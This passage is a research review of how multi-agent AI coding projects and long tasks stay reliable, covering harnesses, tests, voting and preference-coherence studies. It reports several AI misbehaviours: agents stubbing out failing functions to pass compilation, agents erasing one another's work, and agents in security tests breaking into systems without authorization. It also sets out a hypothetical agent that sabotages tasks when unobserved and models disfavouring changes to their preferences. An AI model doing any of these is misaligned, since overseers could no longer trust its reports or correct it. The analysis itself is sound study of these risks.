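Like the note in Paul Christiano's example of the novelist, the feature list keeps the goal fixed while each session does one part. A session that is about to stop can see from the list that 120 features still fail, whether or not the model has a preference for finishing the site. But the list contains only the features the first session identified, and later sessions could change it. According to AI Engineer (2026), Anthropic's team stored the list in JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite it in that format.

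### A reviewer that doesn't write the code

A later Anthropic harness divides the work among three agents (InfoQ, April 2026). A planner expands a request of a few sentences into a full specification. A generator writes the program in stages. An evaluator clicks through the running program as a user would, scores it, and sends it back if any score falls below a set level. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agree in writing on what will count as finished.

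Anthropic used a separate evaluator because agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. Even then, early evaluators found real faults, reasoned that they didn't matter, and approved the work. The engineer who built the harness decided how strict the evaluator should be, reading its logs for judgments that seemed wrong and rewriting its instructions several times.

To see what the harness added, the engineer gave a single agent and the three agents together the same one-sentence request for a program that makes retro video games. Both runs used Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked right, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three agents' program made games that worked, apart from some odd physics and a wall the player couldn't get past.

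The harness did better in this comparison, but it cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. For the same money, the engineer could have run the single agent 20 times and kept the best result. The planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the harness and the single agent were not building quite the same thing.

The engineer then tried to simplify the harness. The first attempt removed so much at once that the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer switched to removing one part at a time. Some parts had become unnecessary because the models had improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as its context window filled, so an older harness regularly cleared the window and started a fresh agent from written notes. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer dropped the resets. Opus 4.6 could work for over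 two hours without dividing the job into stages, so the engineer removed the stages too.

The system kept its planner and evaluator. Without the planner, the generator built a program with fewer features. The evaluator still caught omissions, such as a record button that didn't record in a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build. But the evaluator had become a waste of money for tasks the new model could do reliably by itself.

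Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* argues that a harness rests on assumptions about what the model can't do alone, which go out of date as models improve. This is a problem for Ryan Greenblatt's hope that long-range steering would stay in instructions that people write and can read. When engineers drop part of a harness because the model no longer needs it, some of the steering moves into the model, where people may not be able to read it.

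### Tests in place of a manager

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes a larger project that relied mainly on tests to keep its agents on course. Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. They wrote 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The result could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passed 99 percent of most compiler test suites.

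No agent was in charge. Each one claimed a task by creating a file with the task's name, did the work, merged it with what the others had done, and deleted the file. A loop then started a new session. Agents usually picked the next most obvious problem, which they could identify from the failing tests.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He warned that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or Claude would solve the wrong problem. He also adapted them to the model's weaknesses. Claude can't tell the time and would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run only 1 or 10 percent of them. Late in the project, new features began to break old ones, so he set up automatic checks that blocked such changes.

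The agents eventually reached a limit that better tests could not remove. Carlini tried hard to fix several remaining faults, but the repairs often broke something else. Programs built with the agents' compiler ran more slowly than programs built with GCC, a standard compiler, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. For one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, their compiler produced over 60 kilobytes of code when the limit was 32, so GCC had to be used for that step. In a review quoted by the blogger Willison, Chris Lattner, who created widely used compiler software, compared the result to a competent textbook implementation by a strong undergraduate team.

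### When more agents got less done

Adding agents helped Carlini only while the work was easy to divide. When hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by having GCC compile most of the files and using the agents' compiler for a random few. If Linux then failed to run, the bug had to come from those few files, and different agents could look for different bugs.

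Cursor had similar trouble with agents of equal rank. Wilson Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that the agents coordinated through a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and 20 of them got through about as much work as two or three. A better locking method made the system more robust, but agents still avoided difficult tasks in favour of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for making the whole program work.

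Cursor then separated the roles. Planners studied the code and created tasks, workers completed them without considering the project as a whole, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of agents organized this way spent close to a week writing a web browser of more than a million lines, though the line count doesn't measure the browser's quality. In another project, agents spent over three weeks replacing a framework in Cursor's own product. Their version passed early checks but still needed careful review when Lin wrote about it.

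More structure did not always help. Cursor added an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts between workers, but it slowed the workers down, and they could already resolve conflicts themselves. Lin concluded that agents drift and duplicate work when they have too little structure, and that too much makes the system fragile.

Cursor's workers closely resemble Greenblatt's myopic employee, and its planners resemble the manager who redirects him. The failure of the earlier arrangement suggests that good workers are not enough when nobody is responsible for the whole project. The planners were also language models. People wrote their instructions, but the models decided what the project needed next, so people were no longer doing all the steering. Carlini's agents managed without planners, possibly because they could often find their next task in a long list of failing tests.

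### Moving Bun to another language

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) gives the most detailed account of an engineer supervising such a project. Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript programs and consisted of about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. He wanted to rewrite it in Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

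He first spent three hours with Claude working out how to express common patterns from the Zig code in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions in a guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the code, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Another agent then made the corrections.

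The translated program didn't run at first. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness divided among 64 agents. Once the program started, the agents worked through Bun's existing tests, which made more than a million checks. Two days after the first full run of the tests, the number of test files with failures had dropped from 972 to 23. The job took 11 days and cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

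Sumner watched the agents for most of those 11 days and stepped in several times. About two minutes into the main translation, agents began running commands that set aside or erased one another's unfinished work, so he had Claude ban those commands. When he later asked for every part of the program to compile, agents got it to compile by replacing functions that had errors with empty ones. He noticed that such workarounds came with suspiciously long comments, and told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to justify it. Like the shuttle's software group, he fixed the process that produced the faults instead of fixing each fault by hand.

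The tests missed some faults that the translation introduced. By July, people had found and fixed 19 of them, mostly in code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, a check in Bun's Zig code always ran, but the Rust version of the check is left out of the finished program. In one place, the check included a step that the program needed, so that step was left out too. Still, the new version was good enough for Anthropic to put it into its coding tool in June. Willison (2026) confirmed that the tool included it by finding the unreleased version's number in his own copy.

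This is good evidence that agents with written plans, tests and reviewers can complete a job that would take people months, but weaker evidence that such a job can be done without someone who cares about the result. The new program was meant to do what the old one did, so the agents never had to choose a goal. When something happened that the harness was not designed to handle, Sumner noticed and changed the harness, as Carlini had when his agents all fixed the same bug.

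### A million steps without an error

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is the purest example of local competence combined with structure. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Language models that tried to write out the whole solution succeeded with five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

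In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate agent. Each agent saw the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It replied with the next move and the resulting position, and the next agent started from that position. The agents used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in long reasoning.

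For each move, the system kept asking for answers until one had k more votes than any other. If an answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The right answer has to win the vote on all 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of completing the puzzle is the chance of winning a single vote raised to the power of 1,048,575. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is wrong, roughly the rate the researchers measured. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run is practically zero. Requiring the winner to lead by two votes raises it to about 35 percent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

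The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so longer puzzles need few extra votes per move. The number of moves assigned to each agent matters far more. An agent that is right 99 percent of the time on one move will get all of 500 moves right less than 1 percent of the time, so most of its votes are useless. By the researchers' formula, giving each such agent 500 moves instead of one would make the million-move puzzle cost more than 100 times as much.

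Voting also requires that agents make different mistakes. When Meyerson and colleagues put the same 10,000 moves to the model twice, it got no move wrong both times. In the full run, however, some moves were unusually hard, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers had found that very long or badly formatted answers were often confused, so the system discarded them instead of repairing them. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

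The method suits this puzzle because the puzzle has a known solution. Meyerson and colleagues gave the models the strategy, to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one. The strategy fixes one correct answer for every position, so software can compare votes exactly. The researchers could also measure the error rate beforehand. They note that models usually suggest the same strategy if nobody gives them one, and that a short program could solve the puzzle.

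None of the agents needed to want the disks on the last peg, so the experiment shows that a very long task can succeed without anything that wants its goal while the work is under way. But Nate Soares's argument concerns projects in which surprises keep making the plan obsolete. The rules of this puzzle never changed, and the plan the researchers wrote beforehand was right for every position.

Research has no such list of correct steps. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A different model had a similar outcome on one of the questions. Two cases can't establish a general rule, and the original authors may have been hard on rivals to their own papers. But the results fit the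 pattern of the software projects, where agents did best when they could use tests to check whether they had succeeded, and research has no equivalent test for whether a finding is worth publishing.

### How much the model contributes

A good harness doesn't seem to be enough to let weaker models finish the same projects, even slowly. Carlini also gave the compiler project to earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that compiled Linux. Carlini doesn't say that he kept the harness the same throughout, so some of the improvement may have come from better tests. Lin also found large differences between models. GPT-5.2 stayed on task in long projects, while Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts. However, he thought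 the wording of the instructions mattered more than either the model or the harness.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has tracked this progress with a measure called the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. By May, METR had reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest its tasks can measure reliably.

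A longer task horizon doesn't show where the reliability comes from. As with hospital checks, halving the uncorrected errors allows tasks about twice as long, whether the model makes half as many errors or a reviewer catches half of them. Harnesses also improved over these years, and Cursor told Fortune (2026) that its experiment depended both on models that stay coherent for longer and on the software that coordinates them.

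A small study by Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, suggests that the model's own abilities matter a lot. They designed short tests of qualities such as persistence and adaptability. Agents' scores on a simple adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. The researchers call this result preliminary. Better models tend to do better on most tests, so the correlation doesn't prove that adaptability makes the repairs succeed. But it fits Soares's view that finding a way past obstacles is part of being good at long tasks.

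Anthropic's three agents built a working game, which a single agent using the same model had failed to do. Newer models given the same project as older ones got further and needed less structure. A harness seems to help most with tasks slightly too hard for the model alone, and those tasks change with each new model.

### Random failures and consistent ones

When an agent fails at a long task, it may fail differently each time or miss in the same direction every time. The second kind of failure is more worrying if the agent is pursuing a goal that nobody intended. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind models produce. One of them is Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, whose 2023 survey had found that people judge smarter entities to be less coherent. They used a standard formula from statistics:

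error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

Suppose two agents each attempt a software repair many times, and ten tests check every attempt. The first agent always fails the same two tests. The second fails each of the ten tests in a random fifth of its attempts. Both have an error of 0.2. The first agent's results never change, so its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. The second agent passes each test 80 percent of the time, which is 0.2 short of the target, so its bias² is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and its error-incoherence is 0.16 ÷ 0.2 = 0.8.

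Hägele and colleagues tested models from the middle of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take more reasoning, which explains part of this. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were also more incoherent, although about as accurate. This doesn't establish that long reasoning causes the incoherence, because an already confused model may go on for longer, as Meyerson and colleagues saw in their puzzle.

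The effect of a model's size was less clear. In one family of models, larger versions were less incoherent on easy questions but about as incoherent, or slightly more so, on the hardest ones. They made fewer errors on both. A model can therefore complete longer tasks while its remaining failures become more random. For example, if its error falls from 0.5 to 0.1 while its error-incoherence rises from 0.3 to 0.8, its variance still falls from 0.15 to 0.08.

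Random failures are easier for a harness designer to handle than systematic ones. In the example above, voting would remove most of the second agent's mistakes but none of the first agent's. Hägele and colleagues confirmed that combining several answers makes errors less random, but pointed out that some actions are irreversible, so an agent can't always repeat them.

Hägele and colleagues also concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI steadily pursuing a goal it wasn't trained for. Their example was an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry.

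Critics replied that the measure can't support this. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, describes a hypothetical model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, but that is no reason to think it won't pursue goals contrary to ours. By the same measure, a broken model that gives one answer to every question is perfectly coherent. The critique adds that a model's bias can come from a lack of ability rather than from pursuing the wrong goal.

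An agent with a harmful goal could even have a high error-incoherence score. Suppose an agent deliberately spoils a task whenever it finds that nobody is checking, which happens in 1 run out of 50, and does the task properly in the rest. Its error is 0.02 and its bias² is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so its variance is 0.0196. Its error-incoherence is therefore 0.98, which would make its failures look almost entirely random even though they were all deliberate.

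In a reply, one of the researchers accepted some of the criticism, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, that the study measured only whether errors are consistent across attempts, and that some of the writing had overstated what the findings imply for superintelligent AI. Later versions of the paper use the narrower term "error-incoherence". The researchers acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined correct result, which limits what it can detect about hidden goals.

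The finding about long tasks holds despite this criticism, at least for the models tested. It counts against the assumption that a model capable of long reasoning must fail in a consistent direction. But Soares's claim is about whether a system returns to an outcome after something blocks it, and a score based only on final results doesn't measure that. Christiano's test would come closer by giving an agent a goal, putting obstacles in its way, and then asking it to pursue something else.

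## What the cases share, and where AI agents differ from employees

The cases range from a day's typing to decades of naval flight operations. For each one, the table lists the people and structure involved, the measured results, and whether anyone measured the workers' preferences.

| Case | Length of the work | Who held the project goal | What corrected errors | Measured effect | Workers' preferences measured? |
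|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry in Mysore | One day's typing, repeated for months | The firm | Double entry, piece rates, optional targets | Targets raised output by about 6% on days when workers chose them | Partly, through contract choices |
| Student deadline experiments | Weeks | Each student | Deadlines | No clear benefit in later experiments | Yes, in one experiment |
| Surgical checklists | Hours | The surgical team | Checks read aloud at three pauses | Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals, but not significantly in Ontario | No |
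| Hospital handoffs | Days | The doctors | Written notes, repeating the main points | Errors fell by 23%, with no control group | No |
| Indian textile mills | Months of daily production | The owners | Defect records, daily meetings | Defects fell by 32% | No |
| Large projects | Years | Sponsors | Varied | 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule | No |
| Shuttle flight software | Decades | NASA and the software managers | Change board, independent testers | Estimated risk of a fatal software error during ascent fell from 1 in 600 to 1 in 4,400 | No |
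| Aircraft carriers | Decades, with changing crews | Officers and senior enlisted specialists | Constant cross-checking | About one serious uncorrected error per million settings | No |
| AI agents writing a compiler | Two weeks | The engineer | Tests | Compiled Linux, with help from GCC | No |
| AI agents translating Bun | 11 days | The engineer | Tests, reviewers, the Rust compiler | Test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days | No |
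| AI agents solving the Towers of Hanoi | 1,048,575 moves | The researchers | Votes on every move | No errors | No |

Researchers measured preferences only among the typists and the students, whose tasks were simple. Nobody tested the shuttle's programmers or the mills' managers for circular choices or present bias. That people with inconsistent preferences finish long, difficult projects is therefore an inference. More than three in four Dutch adults made some inconsistent choices in an experiment, so a team of 275 programmers almost certainly included many people who would have done the same. But the few people who kept a project on course may have been more consistent than their colleagues, at least about the project.

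In the successful cases, people could usually correct a bad step before it spoiled later ones, and they had a standard to check it against, such as a defect score or a test. Someone other than the person doing the step also knew what finished work looked like and had a reason to insist on it. Without such a person, work can go unfinished. In the student experiments, participants knew exactly what they had to hand in, but nobody chased them for it, and many never finished.

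This pattern may partly reflect which projects researchers can study. Researchers can report a defect rate only if someone has defined a defect, so work with vaguer standards, such as developing a new theory, rarely produces comparable figures. Developers can give AI agents the same conditions, but agents differ from employees in ways that affect how well those conditions work.

### What employees want besides the project's success

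An employee who is indifferent to a project usually still wants her pay, a good reputation and no trouble with her boss. These wants last from one task to the next, so they guide her when she has no instructions. A clerk who notices that she has the wrong forms may report it because she expects her manager would otherwise blame her for a month of useless records. So even the myopic employee in Ryan Greenblatt's comparison partly directs her own work. If firms are reliable partly because their employees have such wants, they are weaker evidence about AI agents that lack them.

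Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether something like pay would motivate AI models. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes and found that each model's choices fitted a consistent ranking. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures as competition entries. The prompt said that if a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was either high or low in that model's ranking.

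A panel of AI judges, who did not know which outcome was at stake, preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When a model was instead told that the competition was important and that it had to perform well, the judges preferred its entry 76.8 percent of the time. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and funding a cause is not quite the same as paying a wage. But the experiment gives developers little reason to think they can motivate these models the way a firm motivates its staff.

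This difference can also favour agents. An employee may hide a fault to protect her bonus, like the South Carolina teacher who gave her students the answers to a test. A model that works equally hard whatever it stands to gain has no such reason to cheat, and it may be easier to reassign. But it can still cut corners, as Bun's agents did when they replaced faulty functions with empty ones.

Models also favor some tasks over others. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. When the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task, models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be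 unwelcome. That could be a problem in a long project, where somebody has to report that the plan has failed. However, the experiment didn't test whether models withhold bad news when asked for it directly.

An employee's wish to stay out of trouble also limits how far she will go to finish a task. A buyer who can't get a part on time is unlikely to break into the supplier's warehouse. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that agents taking part in security tests had broken into real organizations' systems without authorization. Persistence within an assigned task can evidently do harm, and it doesn't require unified preferences that outlast the task.

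### Learning on the job

Employees improve as they work. The typists in Mysore got better at choosing contracts that suited them, and sailors learned one job on a carrier while teaching another. A language model's weights usually stay the same throughout a project, so each session begins with the same abilities and weaknesses as the last. If nobody records a mistake in the notes or tests, the agent may repeat it in later sessions.

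The people who direct agents seem to improve with practice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers submitted about 12 percent more code changes when they began using AI tools, and after nine months of use they submitted about twice as many as before they started. The tools also improved over this period, and the study could not separate that improvement from the effect of practice. If practice explains much of the gain, some of an agent's apparent reliability comes from its user's experience, and the company loses it when that user leaves.

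For long projects, fixed weights are mostly a disadvantage, because an agent can't develop the judgment that a site manager gains in her second year. But agents can share a written lesson much faster than people can. Jarred Sumner's translation guide was available to all his agents at once, whereas the Navy had to keep training new sailors. Fixed weights also prevent a model from acquiring a new lasting goal during a project, although notes could still mislead later sessions.

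### Copies with the same blind spots

A firm can ask a second employee to check the first one's work, and a harness can ask a second agent. Either check is more useful if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the one being reviewed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using existing records of their answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. In another set, with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent if they had picked at random.

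Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. Part of this agreement could come from faulty answer keys, because two models that both give the correct answer will appear to share an error when the key is wrong.

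Shared errors can make voting useless. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right on more than 99 percent of questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority in a real vote among 15 models was right only 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so they could outvote the ones that were right.

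The same problem affects AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that a grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. If the grader would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer as correct.

Human reviewers make the same criticisms much less often than AI reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two human reviewers. This suggests that the disagreement among underwriters can be useful, because people who judge differently are more likely to catch one another's mistakes.

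Using a different model as the reviewer may help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), models looked for 150 errors planted in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by another company's model found 56.7 percent.

This is weak evidence, because two reviews by the other company's best model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. The gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song also found problems in the records of the same-model reviews and excluded one run whose origin was uncertain.

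On balance, these findings suggest that employees check one another's work better than agents do. A harness can partly compensate by running tests, because a program that crashes will fail its test even if every agent approved it. Voting among copies of a model also removes random errors, but not errors the copies share.

### When work outpaces its reviewers

Greenblatt's manager has time to review the employee's work before setting the next task. This becomes hard when AI multiplies the work, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before anyone merges it. By April 2026, active developers were each submitting about twice as many as before the announcement, and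 the company's total was 3.1 times its earlier level. AI had written about 90 percent of them, according to the company's labels.

The number of people reviewing pull requests grew by only half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

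The total number of pull requests also tripled, so unreviewed work grew faster than these percentages suggest. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, each 100 had grown to about 310, of which about 99 had no human review. The median reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Some of those approvals may be no more informative than the ticked boxes in Ontario's operating rooms.

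The company's records show no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and fixes were no more common than new features in the two weeks after a merge. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and give little indication of how hard the code will be to maintain. The company also wanted its staff to use AI and set no limit on their spending, so other firms may see smaller gains.

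This difference weakens the comparison with employees but doesn't invalidate it. People at the company still decided what to build, and they could slow the agents enough for reviewers to keep up, though they would lose some of the gain. But the company's official target counted only merged pull requests, so the figure improved while people were checking a smaller share of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of neglect when an employer rewards only the part of a job that is easy to measure. The mills' owners could see from their records when something was wrong, but a company whose AI tools both write and review its code needs another way to find out.

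### How training could move the steering into the model

In Greenblatt's arrangement, people steer the agents by writing instructions. Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the 2023 discussion that this was unlikely to last if developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, because the agents' preferences might then become harder to see and control. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the developer adjusts its weights to make the behavior in successful attempts more likely.

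The argument is strongest for long tasks. Suppose an agent must recover from ten setbacks to finish a task. If it recovers from 90 percent of setbacks, it will finish 35 percent of the time. If it recovers from 99 percent, it will finish 90 percent of the time. On a task with a single setback, the same improvement raises the success rate only from 90 to 99 percent. Training on long tasks therefore strongly rewards whatever in the model notices a setback and gets the work back on course. A model that can do this itself needs less help from its harness, and Anthropic's engineers found that they could remove parts of theirs with newer models.

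Training of this kind reinforces anything that leads to a high score, without specifying what the model should want, so Nate Soares expects the model to end up with a tangle of wants that went along with success. A firm also rewards employees for results, but it hires adults whose wants come from elsewhere and are fairly familiar to their managers. The training that teaches an AI agent its skills may also shape what it wants.

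People may not be able to read those aims in the model's chain of thought, either. Kokotajlo imagined a model that uses euphemisms when reasoning about whether its aims conflict with people's. Another participant expected developers to train agents this way anyway, because they would gain a great deal from it.

Developers can reward a model for pursuing whatever goal someone assigns. A commenter on Soares's essay distinguished being able to pursue goals from having one. In this view, an assistant can work hard toward an outcome as one step in doing what a person asked, without any larger plan of its own. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of tasks, asking it to speed up one program, translate another and remove a feature from a third. A model that always tried to make programs faster would fail at most of these tasks. The best way to score well is to find out what the user wants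 and pursue that.

This answer shows that training on long tasks need not produce a model with one fixed goal. But the training tasks all have scores as well as assigned goals. If the scores come from tests, a model that has learned to pass them may do as well in training as a model that has learned to do what people ask. A developer could tell the two apart only on tasks where passing the tests and doing the job require different actions. According to another participant, Paul Christiano himself thought that trained systems were likely to want reward. Such a system would accept a new assignment from anyone who controlled its score, until it found an easier way to raise the score.

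In his review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Steven Byrnes raised the possibility of designing an agent's wants so that betrayal doesn't look attractive in unfamiliar situations. He thought the idea was sound in principle but was sceptical about how to do it in practice.

Hägele and colleagues trained models of several sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. In larger models, a larger share of the remaining error came from inconsistency rather than from aiming at the wrong place. This is a small piece of evidence that a model can learn what to aim for sooner than it learns to aim steadily. But these models learned by copying correct steps, not from scores on finished tasks, so the experiment doesn't test the training process that worries Kokotajlo.

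### Whether models' preferences are becoming more coherent

More consistent choices are one possible sign that training has given a model lasting goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then checked sets of three outcomes for circles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles as expected utility theory requires. On more than 60 percent of open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option they had ranked highest.

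In a finding that bears directly on control, larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which someone had reversed the models' present preferences. Mazeika and colleagues call the pattern concerning but say it does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

Later studies found similar consistency in other kinds of choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices among risky investments and found transitivity scores ranging from 0.957 to a perfect 1. Wang and colleagues found fewer circular preferences in more capable models, even when the models had to do the tasks they chose. For tasks from real occupations, however, this trend was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded models that strongly favoured options in a particular position.

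Consistency at one moment doesn't guarantee consistency over time. Mazeika and colleagues also asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. A hyperbolic discount curve closely fitted GPT-4o's choices, and such curves fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. An agent that reapplied such a curve each day would sometimes abandon its earlier plans, as people with present bias do. But the models only answered questions about money and did not have to carry out a plan.

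*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct challenge. It tested five models on choices like those in *Utility Engineering*, either with no context or while they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes stayed much the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of 10 to 1 into about 25 to 1 or 4 to 1.

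Trhlik and colleagues also had the models compare countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its choices significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between contexts, more than any other model they tested. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so in 15. More capable models may therefore have more coherent preferences within one context but adapt them more when the context changes, which would not make their preferences more unified.

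Some of these shifts may be good writing. A model that writes a Reddit post may choose what a typical Reddit user would say, just as Amartya Sen's dinner guest follows a rule of politeness and leaves the last apple. If so, the assignment decides which values the model expresses. That fits the view that models pursue whatever goal someone gives them, but it also makes a safety test in one context weaker evidence of how a model will behave in another.

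A model can also rank outcomes consistently without acting on that ranking, as Zhou and Ackerman found when they offered high-ranked outcomes as rewards. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions better than their stated preferences did. An engineer who wants to know what an agent will do in the third week of a project would therefore learn more by watching how it handles setbacks than by asking what it prefers.

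An agent also needs a consistent picture of what its user wants. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested models' estimates of how much a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that she would pay $10 to swap the clock for the lamp. Ford and colleagues found that no single utility function could faithfully summarize the models' answers. An agent that relied on such estimates could make inconsistent purchases for its user even if its own preferences were coherent.
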